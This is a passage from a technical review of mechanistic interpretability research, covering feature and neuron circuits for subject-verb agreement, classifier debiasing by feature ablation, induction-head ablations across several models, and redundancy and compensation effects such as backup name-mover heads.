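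m = ln P(are) − ln P(is)

which is low when the model prefers the right verb. Suppose a feature has activation a on "The teacher" and a′ on "The teachers". If the feature helps the model choose "is", replacing a with a′ should raise m. This is a counterfactual ablation of one feature. Marks and colleagues estimate the resulting change in m from gradients, as

score = (a′ − a) × (average of ∂m/∂a at ten values between a and a′)

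The estimate resembles EAP-IG, but it interpolates the feature's own activation instead of the two texts. In an invented example, a feature for singular nouns has an activation of 4 on "teacher" and 0 on "teachers". With an average gradient of −0.3, its score is (0 − 4) × (−0.3) = 1.2, so replacing 4 with 0 multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by about 3.3. A feature with a negative score lowers the odds of the correct verb. Estimates from a single gradient were also good for most features, but they were too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. EAP had also underestimated the first MLP block.

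The autoencoders missed between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations, so Marks and colleagues scored the error terms too. A circuit then consists of every feature and error term whose absolute score exceeds a threshold.

### Keeping the behaviour and removing it

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests a circuit for subject-verb agreement by setting each component outside it to its mean value at the same token position, then measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains on new sentences. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved more than half of that preference, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half.

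The first figure slightly favours the features because it counts an error term as one node, although an error term is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms, performance fell sharply, so the features alone can't sustain the behaviour. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. They also left the first two layers intact, because features there mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

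The reverse test is better evidence that the mechanism is local. Marks and colleagues ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, including every error term. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the preference for the right verb, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to get the same result. If the error terms contained a second copy of the subject's number, it was not enough to preserve the behaviour.

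Preserving half of the behaviour takes nearly a hundred nodes because all the steps are needed, but ablating a few nodes is enough to remove it because that breaks an essential step. The number of nodes needed to remove the behaviour is therefore a poor estimate of the size of the mechanism.

### What the agreement features respond to

For sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. The circuit contains two pathways. In one, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural, and later features promote verbs of the same number. The other begins the same way but also uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. Attention then moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.

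The circuit for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit, so the model treats two different grammatical structures in largely the same way. The labels are also fairly dependable. Machine-learning researchers who rated units for interpretability gave the highest-scoring features in the relative-clause task an average of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the corresponding neurons.

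However, the 86-node circuit preserved only 21% of the model's preference. Marks and colleagues report half or more for circuits of under 100 nodes. Their figure is presumably higher because it is an average over four sentence types, some of them much simpler. The two labelled pathways explain part of the behaviour in readable terms, but most of what preserves the preference on these sentences lies outside them.

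Neither test measures specificity, meaning whether the ablation affects only the choice of verb form. The measure m compares two forms of one verb, so it would not detect damage to, for example, the choice between "it" and "they" later in the sentence. Features for plural subjects could easily contribute to both choices.

### A fairer comparison with neurons

The figure of 1,500 neurons depends heavily on where Marks and colleagues measured them. Their "neurons" were single coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B with the activations inside the MLP blocks, before the projection back to the stream, and needed circuits about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each inner activation separately, which favours aligning meaningful quantities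 with single neurons during training. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the output.

Scoring the neurons by relevance patching instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. With this scoring, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. These neurons are not a complete circuit, because the attention heads kept running normally in these tests and a complete circuit must also include whatever carries the subject's number to the verb.

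Arora and colleagues got the same result when they scored neurons without the altered sentence, using zero as the baseline. This matters for behaviours that have no natural matching text. A small circuit therefore accounts for agreement whether it is built from features learned by an autoencoder or from the model's own neurons, which makes it less likely that the circuit's small size is a product of the autoencoder.

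### Ablating what a classifier should ignore

Marks and colleagues applied ablation in a method called SHIFT, in which a person reads the features in a classifier's circuit and ablates those irrelevant to its task. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender.

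The circuit behind the classifier's answers contained 67 features. For each one, Marks and colleagues looked at the passages where it was most active and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

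They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives P, its accuracy when profession is counted as the right answer, and G, its accuracy when gender is. Because the four groups are equal in size, the classifier's average accuracy at predicting profession is P + G − 50 on the pairings seen in training and P − G + 50 on the reversed pairings (female professors and male nurses).

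| Classifier | Profession, P (%) | Gender, G (%) | Training pairings (%) | Reversed pairings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 features ablated by judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
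| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

This is unusually good evidence that an ablation is specific. The classifier nearly stopped relying on gender and became much better at detecting profession, so the ablation can't have worked by general damage. Accuracy on the training pairings fell by about seven points, but a classifier trained on balanced data scored 92.4% on the same pairings, so the loss is about what one would expect from removing a cue that had made them easy.

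Choosing the features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with balanced labels, which a real user of SHIFT would not have. Neurons did much worse, even when chosen with those labels. But these neurons were again output coordinates, so the comparison has the fault that Arora and colleagues identified. Inner MLP neurons might have done better.

### Single units with large effects

In a few cases, one unit is enough to change the answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

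Goel and colleagues traced the fall in accuracy to attention. Features that detect harm contribute to the keys, a refusal feature contributes to the query, and together they lower the attention score on the correct answer. Steering against that one refusal feature brought accuracy back up from 48% to 93%. Negative steering is a stronger intervention than ablation because it can push a feature past zero, but damage to the model could hardly have produced this recovery. They present the work as preliminary.

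Arora and colleagues found a comparable neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for that question had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The group for the general idea of a state was the only one they could rescale without ever changing the top answer.

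They then scaled the activation of the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value on 50 such questions. On most of them, rescaling this one neuron could change the model's answer from the capital to the state. That fits a two-step process in which the model first finds Texas and then its capital, since interfering with the second step leaves the result of the first. The neuron controls what kind of place the model names, and other units determine which one.

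### Features for attention, and circuits scored by KL

These examples mostly trace features that are active at a token. Induction also depends on which token a head attends to, and a feature-level account of that needs units for the queries and keys. *Tracing Feature Circuits*, by nuppal (2026), sets out to provide them by replacing all of GPT-2's attention and MLP computations with transcoders, then looking for the features behind a chosen behaviour. One type of transcoder stands in for the MLP blocks, a second for the values, and a third for the queries and keys. The third rebuilds a head's query at one token and its key at another as

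q = b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …  and  k = c + a′₁v₁ + a′₂v₂ + …

where each a is the activation of a query feature, each a′ that of a key feature, and the attention score is q · k / 8. Multiplied out, the score contains one term, aᵢa′ⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)/8, for every pair of active features. With 10 to 20 features active on each side, there are 100 to 400 pairs, as well as terms from the constants b and c.

In the Aunt Sally example, the match between "Aunt" and the information about "Aunt" carried at "Sally" could then appear as one large term among these. Heads in the same layer have different vectors u and v but share the same activations, so ablating one query feature can redirect several heads at once, whereas ablating a single head cannot. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, an earlier paper from 2024, had already traced feature circuits for brackets,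 induction and indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

Researchers can also select features by KL divergence, which needs no named wrong answer, unlike a choice between two verbs. Researchers building a "debugger" for language models tried this on a four-layer character-level model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They removed features layer by layer as long as the KL divergence from the original predictions stayed under a limit. In one short example, zero ablation left 59 features in the circuit. Replacing the removed features with values from similar points in the training text left only 20, because features often occur together and a few largely determine the others.

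They also found features whose removal brought the output closer to the original, more often than they expected by chance. Ablation can improve a logit difference by removing a part that favours a wrong answer. But the KL divergence of a model from itself is zero, so no ablation of the original model could reduce it. The improvement was possible because the comparison started from the autoencoder's reconstruction, which already differed from the original. One plausible explanation is that removing a feature sometimes cancels part of the reconstruction error. If so, the feature's score partly reflects the autoencoder's mistakes, and a selection rule that discards it may be reducing reconstruction error more than finding the model's circuit.

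### Facts spread over readable neurons

Recalling a fact is harder to attribute to a small set of features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what individual neurons contribute to a model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model seems to recall the fact through several paths at once.

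One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in prompts about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its contribution is clear but not specific to either fact, and an existing automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so a neuron can be active in unrelated texts and still contribute a single describable concept in each.

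The agreement circuit's units are readable, and there are few enough of them that ablating them removes the behaviour. A fact can also be represented by readable units, but there may be too many of them for ablation to remove it.

A model whose neurons are readable can still need many of them for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP "experts". This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

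### What the compact cases have in common

A circuit of 200 neurons for agreement is compatible with needing hundreds of thousands on ordinary text, because the two experiments have different requirements. In the agreement experiment, the 200 neurons only have to keep one verb form more probable than another. The other neurons are held at their mean activations, which still give later layers the information that a verb is due in a sentence of this type. In the ordinary-text experiment, the weaker neurons are set to zero, and the rest have to preserve the loss, which depends on everything the model predicts.

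The behaviours also depend on something with very few possible values. A subject is singular or plural, a biography in that dataset is about a man or a woman, and a request seems harmful or it doesn't. One direction in activation space can represent such a distinction in every example. The agreement circuit is compact only after the model has reduced thousands of nouns to "singular" or "plural". Before that, its features are tied to particular words, so Marks and colleagues left the first two layers out of the test.

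A small fixed set of features doesn't account for which name or fact the model gives, because the right answer differs from one prompt to the next. This fits Li and Subramani's result on indirect object identification, where the recurring features seemed to encode only the sentence template. Such a set can specify the kind of answer to give, as the "say a capital" neuron does, without encoding the answer itself.

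Induction has to copy whatever token came next the first time, so it belongs with the names. Marks and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which they discovered by automatically grouping texts that the model seemed to process in similar ways. The features that step from one item to the next worked for many numbers and letters, but the induction features were specific to particular tokens. For example, one detected a repeated context that had been followed by "3" and copied information from that token.

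## What ablation finds when the behaviour is induction

A single attention head can copy any token, so most attempts to localise induction have ablated heads instead of features. The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the heads and how many they removed at once.

### Ablating one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations for their 2022 study, all on small models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer. They zeroed one head at a time and measured in-context learning, by which they meant how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones:

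in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

In intact models with at least two layers, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than earlier in the context. In the models without MLP blocks, almost all of this drop appeared to come from induction heads. For most other heads, ablation made the drop larger. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or by copying. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, copying makes more of a difference, so the drop grows even though the model has got worse.

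They also froze the attention patterns. They recorded every head's attention weights in the intact model, then zeroed one head and made the others reuse those weights. Without MLP blocks, each head's contribution to the logits is then nearly a separate term in a sum, which suits single-head ablation. But freezing the patterns hides the previous-token head's half of the induction circuit. In the Aunt Sally example, an induction head that reuses its old weights still attends to "Sally", so zeroing the previous-token head appears to do little harm.

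Olsson and colleagues regard the evidence from models with MLP blocks as only suggestive. An MLP block might use input from two heads but work reasonably well with either, so the effect of removing one head would understate its importance. The same can happen without MLP blocks when two heads do similar work. In the six-layer model with MLP blocks, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others, and Olsson and colleagues had no explanation for this. They ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the model does.

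Their score also covers much more than induction, since anything that makes later tokens easier to predict contributes to it. To separate the possible causes, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. Across 12 models, ablating the function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more than ablating the induction heads did, especially in the larger models.

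*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) covers models that gained layers during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. When a large enough share of the heads was removed, losing induction heads harmed later-token prediction, which the 2022 score measures, more than losing function-vector heads did. Function-vector heads still mattered more for learning from examples.

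The effect of ablation also depends on the kind of example. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that removing a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B cut performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly random. So removing a few induction heads can seriously impair a large model, at least on tasks close to pattern copying.

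### Removing one head and keeping one head

Singh and colleagues tested a transformer small enough to examine completely, with two layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks. The model read two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third image of one of the two characters, and had to give the matching label. The researchers reassigned the labels for every sequence, so the model had to find the earlier image of the same character and copy the label after it. It was right 99.99% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing between the two labels at random.

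All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy only to about 98%, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. A researcher who removed heads only one at a time might conclude that one head made a small contribution and the other seven made none.

Singh and colleagues then turned off all the second-layer heads except one. The strongest head alone also reached about 98%, and several of the others did well on their own. A head's accuracy closely tracked how much more it attended to the right label than to the wrong one. Removing a head tests whether the other seven can do the task without it, keeping only that head tests whether it can do the task alone, and the answer to both was largely yes.

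They call the heads' contributions additive. Accuracy is a poor measure of this, because two contributions that are each enough for 98% cannot add up to more than 100%. The figures are much better evidence of redundancy. Keeping only one head also means zeroing seven others, which may give the remaining head unnatural inputs. A high score therefore shows that a head can do the task, but a low score doesn't show that it contributes nothing in the intact model.

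The model could also learn the task with only one induction head. When Singh and colleagues trained it with a single second-layer head active, it reached near-perfect accuracy whichever head they chose, though training took somewhat longer. They suggest that the extra heads speed up learning.

The first layer, where three heads attended to the previous token, was redundant in the same way. When Singh and colleagues kept one induction head at a time and removed each previous-token head in turn, only one of the three seemed important. When they kept one previous-token head at a time, each of the three could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The best pair, with one head from each layer, reached 90% on its own when the second layer's value vectors stayed as they were in the intact model.

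Freezing the attention patterns can hide a head's contribution. With the second layer's patterns frozen, removing all three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%. When the patterns could change and the value vectors were frozen instead, removing those heads reduced accuracy to 69.87%. Ablation with frozen patterns, which worked well for finding induction heads, would therefore have missed the three previous-token heads that those induction heads needed.

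This is a tiny model trained on a single task, so its degree of redundancy may not carry over to language models, where single heads sometimes matter more. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed the strongest induction head in each of several small open models. In Pythia 70M this lowered a copying score by 1.41, but zeroing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. An MLP block is a far larger unit than a head, so its larger effect doesn't make it an induction component. The result does show why a large effect on copying is not enough to identify an induction component.

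### Eleven heads in Pythia 410M

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, chose heads by their attention instead of by the effect of removing them. The test set contained 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with the form

filler, A, B, filler, A

where A and B were random tokens and the right continuation was B. For every head, Xu measured how much attention it paid from the second A to B and divided this by the attention it paid to an ordinary position. A head with an induction selectivity of 50 therefore attends to B fifty times as strongly as to a typical other token.

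Many heads in larger models do more than one thing, so it is important to apply this screen to every head. For example, one head in Pythia 410M attends mainly to the first token of the text, with a selectivity of 287, but also has an induction selectivity of 124. Removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on induction, but sorting heads by their main pattern would classify it only as a first-token head.

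After selecting the heads, Xu zeroed them together. Xu also ran a matched control from the same layers, and removed all the heads in those layers to get an upper limit on the damage.

Pythia 410M has 384 heads, and Xu tried several ways of choosing among them. The earliest ranked heads by how varied their output was over training, which favours specialised heads but isn't specific to induction. The last column of the table gives the accuracies as numbers of sequences.

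| Heads removed | How Xu chose them | Accuracy | Fall from baseline | Right answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.7% | – | 74 |
| 6 | General ranking | 2.1% | 43% | 42 |
| 3 | Induction as main or second pattern | 0.85% | 77% | 17 |
| 8 | Induction selectivity of at least 100 | 0.10% | 97% | 2 |
| 11 | Induction selectivity of at least 50 | 0.0% | 100% | 0 |

The improvement from 43% to 77% came from choosing more relevant heads, since the second set was half the size of the first. Most of the first six heads attended to the current or previous token. Going from three heads to eight is better evidence that induction was spread over more heads than the earlier attempts had included. Only three of the eleven heads were among the top 30 in the general ranking.

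Xu compares Pythia 410M with a GPT-2-style model of 124 million parameters. The smaller model had six heads above the threshold, with selectivities of up to 681, while the highest selectivity in Pythia 410M was 203. Xu concludes that the larger model still performed induction but divided it among more heads, each less selective.

The number eleven depends partly on the method. Xu set the threshold at 50 because removing all the heads above it reduced this model's accuracy to zero, so the final row is not an independent test of the threshold. The last three heads account for only two correct answers.

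### What a baseline of 3.7% limits

Pythia 410M got only 74 of the 2,000 sequences right before Xu removed anything. A fall of 100% means that it lost those 74 right answers, and has no bearing on the other 1,926 sequences. Random guessing among the roughly 9,900 possible tokens would get about one sequence in 10,000 right, so the 74 were not luck. The test is hard because A and B appear together only once among some 250 unrelated tokens.

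With a baseline this low, B was probably only narrowly ahead of the next most likely token on many of the 74 sequences, so a modest drop in its probability could have put another token first. After the ablation, the model may still have given B far more probability than it gave other random tokens. Log-probabilities would have shown whether it did, but Xu reports only accuracy for this experiment. The result is good evidence that the eleven heads were necessary for the right answers, but much weaker evidence that removing them eliminated induction.

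Xu also gives no figure for matched random heads in Pythia 410M. In the 124-million-parameter model, removing six selected heads lowered accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, but removing matched random heads also lowered it, to 10.6%. Removing any eleven heads from the relevant layers of Pythia 410M could likewise do some harm.

### Fewer heads at a billion parameters

Xu applied the same threshold to three models that use about a billion parameters per token, and found fewer heads above it. The accuracies again come from 2,000 sequences.

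| Model | Heads in the model | Selected heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In OLMo, ablating two heads did as much damage as ablating all three. In Pythia 1B, it took six ablated heads to bring accuracy down to 0.05% and eleven to bring it to zero. Pythia's mechanism therefore seems to consist of three strong heads and a larger number of weaker ones.

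Head count is an imperfect way to compare models of different shapes. Pythia 1B has a third as many heads as Pythia 410M, but each is four times as wide and can carry more information. Three heads are 2.3% of the total in Pythia 1B, close to the 2.9% that eleven heads make up in Pythia 410M. OLMo's two heads are under 1% of its total, but its baseline accuracy of 1% is only 20 right answers, so the claim that two heads suffice rests on losing 19 of them.

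The random controls also varied more than the table shows. Xu repeated them with nine different draws, matched to the larger sets that a threshold of 10 selects. In Pythia 1B, accuracy after removing random heads ranged from 0.65%, an 84% drop, to 36.05%, a ninefold increase. Xu tested several explanations for the increase, but none worked.

If removing some heads can raise Pythia 1B's accuracy on this test from 4% to 36%, the model is able to copy far more often than it normally does, and other heads usually interfere with copying. Baseline accuracy is then a poor guide to how much induction circuitry a model has.

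For OLMoE, removing even the matched random heads in the table eliminated nearly three quarters of the right answers. Xu attributes this to the many other induction-related heads in those layers. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a control that avoids this problem by choosing random heads only from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores. However, that control doesn't match the heads by layer, which may add another source of error. OLMoE's four heads did pass a different check. On ordinary web text, at places where the next token had appeared earlier, removing them reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing matched random heads.

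Percentages like these do not measure shares of the mechanism. Xu also selected eight heads in Pythia 1B that attend to the previous token, none of them among the three induction heads. Removing these eight also reduced induction accuracy to zero. Both sets can be necessary because the previous-token heads supply the induction heads' input, as in the two-head circuit.

### Features in Gemma 2 2B

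An independent researcher searched at a finer level than heads, training a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a random prefix, two tokens A and B, a short gap, and then A again. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, the model predicted B about 58% of the time, so ablation could reduce accuracy by far more than in Xu's experiment.

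The researcher ranked the features by how much more active they were on these sequences than on matched controls, then ablated the highest-ranked ones together.

| Features removed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Average cost of each added feature (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Removing 50 random features lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the ranking did find features that matter to induction. But the model kept about five sixths of its accuracy without the top 50 features, and removing the last 25 of those made very little difference. Removing the most important head lowered accuracy by about 6.6 points, more than removing the top ten features did.

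The ranking may explain much of this. As with the names in indirect object identification, a feature that encodes one particular B is active on very few sequences, so it ranks low even if copying that token depends on it. The top features probably encode that a repetition has occurred, and the identity of the token to copy is encoded elsewhere. The ablation also affected only one point in the network, so heads in later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens.

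The highest-ranked feature fits this reading. It responds to the second occurrence of a recent word, such as the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." It wasn't active on multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, so it doesn't seem to detect in-context learning in general.

The researcher then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time to find which ones drove this feature. The table shows how the feature's activation changed when the researcher replaced a head's output with zeros or with its mean over the same test sequences.

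| Head in layer 12 | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggested a circuit in which head 3 produces the induction feature, but the circuit disappeared under mean ablation. Head 6, not head 3, had the largest effect on accuracy. Removing head 6 also reduced a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both kinds of ablation, so some links between heads and features don't depend on which kind is used.

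The researcher distrusts the zero-ablation result because zero is an unnatural output for a head, but mean ablation doesn't prove that head 3 is irrelevant. Every test sequence ended in a repeated token, so head 3's mean output may preserve a "this is a repeat" signal and keep the feature active. A better test would take the mean from sequences without repetition. The feature also reads from the residual stream, which all the earlier layers have contributed to, so its source may not be in layer 12.

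The researcher retrained the autoencoder with two other random seeds. Removing the top 50 features lowered performance by 18.8 and 12.2 points, compared with 10.1 in the first run. The features differed between runs, but the top five always included one that detected a repeated token. The qualitative result therefore looks fairly robust, but the exact size of the drop does not.

These results come from one layer of one model, with one size of autoencoder and artificial text, and the researcher warns against relying on the effect sizes. The researcher did not try resample ablation. The mean-ablation result could mean that many heads each contribute a little to the feature, or that several heads can each produce it alone. The researcher leans towards the first explanation, with about 60% confidence.

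*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar disagreement for a related task, in which models copy a number from their written reasoning into the final answer. In a Gemma model, zeroing one head lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, which made that head look dominant. Under mean ablation, a group of heads appeared to share the work. The same task depended on a localised group of heads in a Llama model but on about 17 heads in a Qwen model, where accuracy dropped sharply only after 14 or 15 were removed.

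### How distributed induction is

In these experiments, induction usually depends on more than a few heads, but still on a small fraction of the model. In Pythia 410M, removing three well-chosen heads left about a quarter of the right answers, and removing eight of the 384 heads left almost none. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) attributes 60.8% of one model's gain from copying to the five identified induction heads, and nearly all of the gain to a larger group that includes them.

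The number of induction heads depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In Pythia 1B, thresholds of 50, 30 and 10 give three, six and eleven heads. It also matters whether the researcher selects heads by attention or by effect. Selecting by effect alone can pick out general-purpose heads, as in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, where four of the five heads selected on a copying task were in the first two layers. Selecting by attention leaves out the previous-token heads and MLP blocks that induction may also need, so the eleven induction heads are not a complete circuit.

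The task itself does not require so many heads either. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), a head counted as an induction head if it scored above a fixed threshold on repeated random text. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 such heads. Models with a dedicated copying component had only four outside that component, yet copied better.

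## Why removing one component understates its contribution

When Singh and colleagues removed any one of the eight induction heads in their small model, accuracy barely fell, even though several of those heads could do the task alone. Three different arrangements give this result. Many heads may each add a little to the right token's logit, so that the model can spare any one of them. Another head may already be doing the same work. Or other units may compensate, changing their output once the head is gone in a way that partly offsets the removal. A single ablation can't distinguish these arrangements, and they support different conclusions about what the head normally contributes.

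### Ten heads that only add

Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the right token's logit, and no head responds to the loss of another. With all ten present, the token leads its only rival by 7. If the lead is m, the token's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which gives these losses:

| Heads removed | Lead over the rival | Probability of the right token | Loss in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 99.91% | 0 |
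| 1 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10 | −3 | 4.7% | 3.05 |

The ten single effects add up to about 0.016 nats, half a percent of the effect of removing all ten heads together. A researcher who ran only the single ablations would conclude that these heads hardly matter. This gap arises even though no other component compensates for the removed heads. Log-probability is almost flat when the lead is large and steep once the lead is gone, so removing the last head lowers it by 0.92 nats, nearly 600 times as much as removing the first.

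Accuracy understates a head's contribution even more, because the right token stays ranked first until seven heads are removed. In *The Readout Shortcut*, the Qwen model's accuracy dropped sharply only after 14 or 15 heads were removed. This arithmetic would produce that result, but so would spare copies.

Each removal lowers the lead by exactly 1 logit, whether it comes first or last, so removing one head shows its full contribution. If the joint loss in logits equals the sum of the single losses, the heads' contributions are additive.

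### Spare copies and serial steps

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to describe how several units feed a later one. In an OR gate, the later unit works as long as at least one input is intact, as with two induction heads that can each do the copying alone. In an AND gate, the later unit needs every input, and the two-head induction circuit is a serial version of this. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

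For two units A and B, with E the loss when both are missing, the gates give these results:

| Gate | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Sum of single losses | Gain from restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | E | 0 | E |
| AND | E | E | E | 2E | 0 |
| ADDER | E/2 | E/2 | E | E | E/2 |

The last column shows the result of instead restoring A's original activation in a run on an altered text. This method identifies both members of an OR pair but neither member of an AND pair.

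Most automatic searches only remove components. If A and B form an OR pair, removing A first changes nothing, so a greedy search discards it. B then becomes essential, and the search keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two, and which one depends on the search order. A gradient taken at the intact model finds neither. Chen and colleagues therefore run one search by removal and another by restoration, then compare the results. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only removal finds it, to an OR gate if only restoration finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. Across 30 runs with different random seeds, circuits from the combined search varied less than circuits from removal alone.

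The classification was tested on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same unit and measuring the KL divergence. For AND gates, removing one connection increased the divergence about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The inputs to an OR gate also came almost entirely from heads with the same function in the known circuit, as one would expect if they duplicate one another.

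KL divergence is a poor way to tell an OR gate from an ADDER gate, though. In the example of ten heads that only add, the divergence is 0.0007 nats after one removal and 0.0040 after two, a sixfold increase that looks like a weak OR gate. Chen and colleagues also point out that some ADDER connections are misclassified if one search keeps many more connections than the other.

### The backup name-mover heads

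The best-known case of compensation comes from the same task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from GPT-2 small's output, starting with the heads that write directly to the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out (the layer comes first, then the head, both counted from zero). At the end of the sentence, these "name-mover heads" attend mostly to the right name and copy it. To check the copying, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's output matrices. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

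Removing all three should have left the model unable to choose between the names. But the logit difference between them fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated their search in the ablated model and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They took the eight with the largest direct effect and named them backup name-mover heads. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two mostly copied the repeated name. The researchers chose the cut-off of eight, and the backups overlap with the ordinary name movers. On more general text, some of them also move names in the intact model.

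The episode led Wang and colleagues to a stricter standard for circuits, which they call completeness. A circuit is complete if removing any set of heads from both the circuit and the whole model leaves the two behaving alike. A circuit that includes only one branch of an OR gate fails, because removing that branch breaks the circuit but not the model, which still has the other. Their 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, compared with the intact model's average logit difference of 3.56.

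They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work when some are missing.

### The Hydra effect

Compensation does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to GPT-2's backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts.

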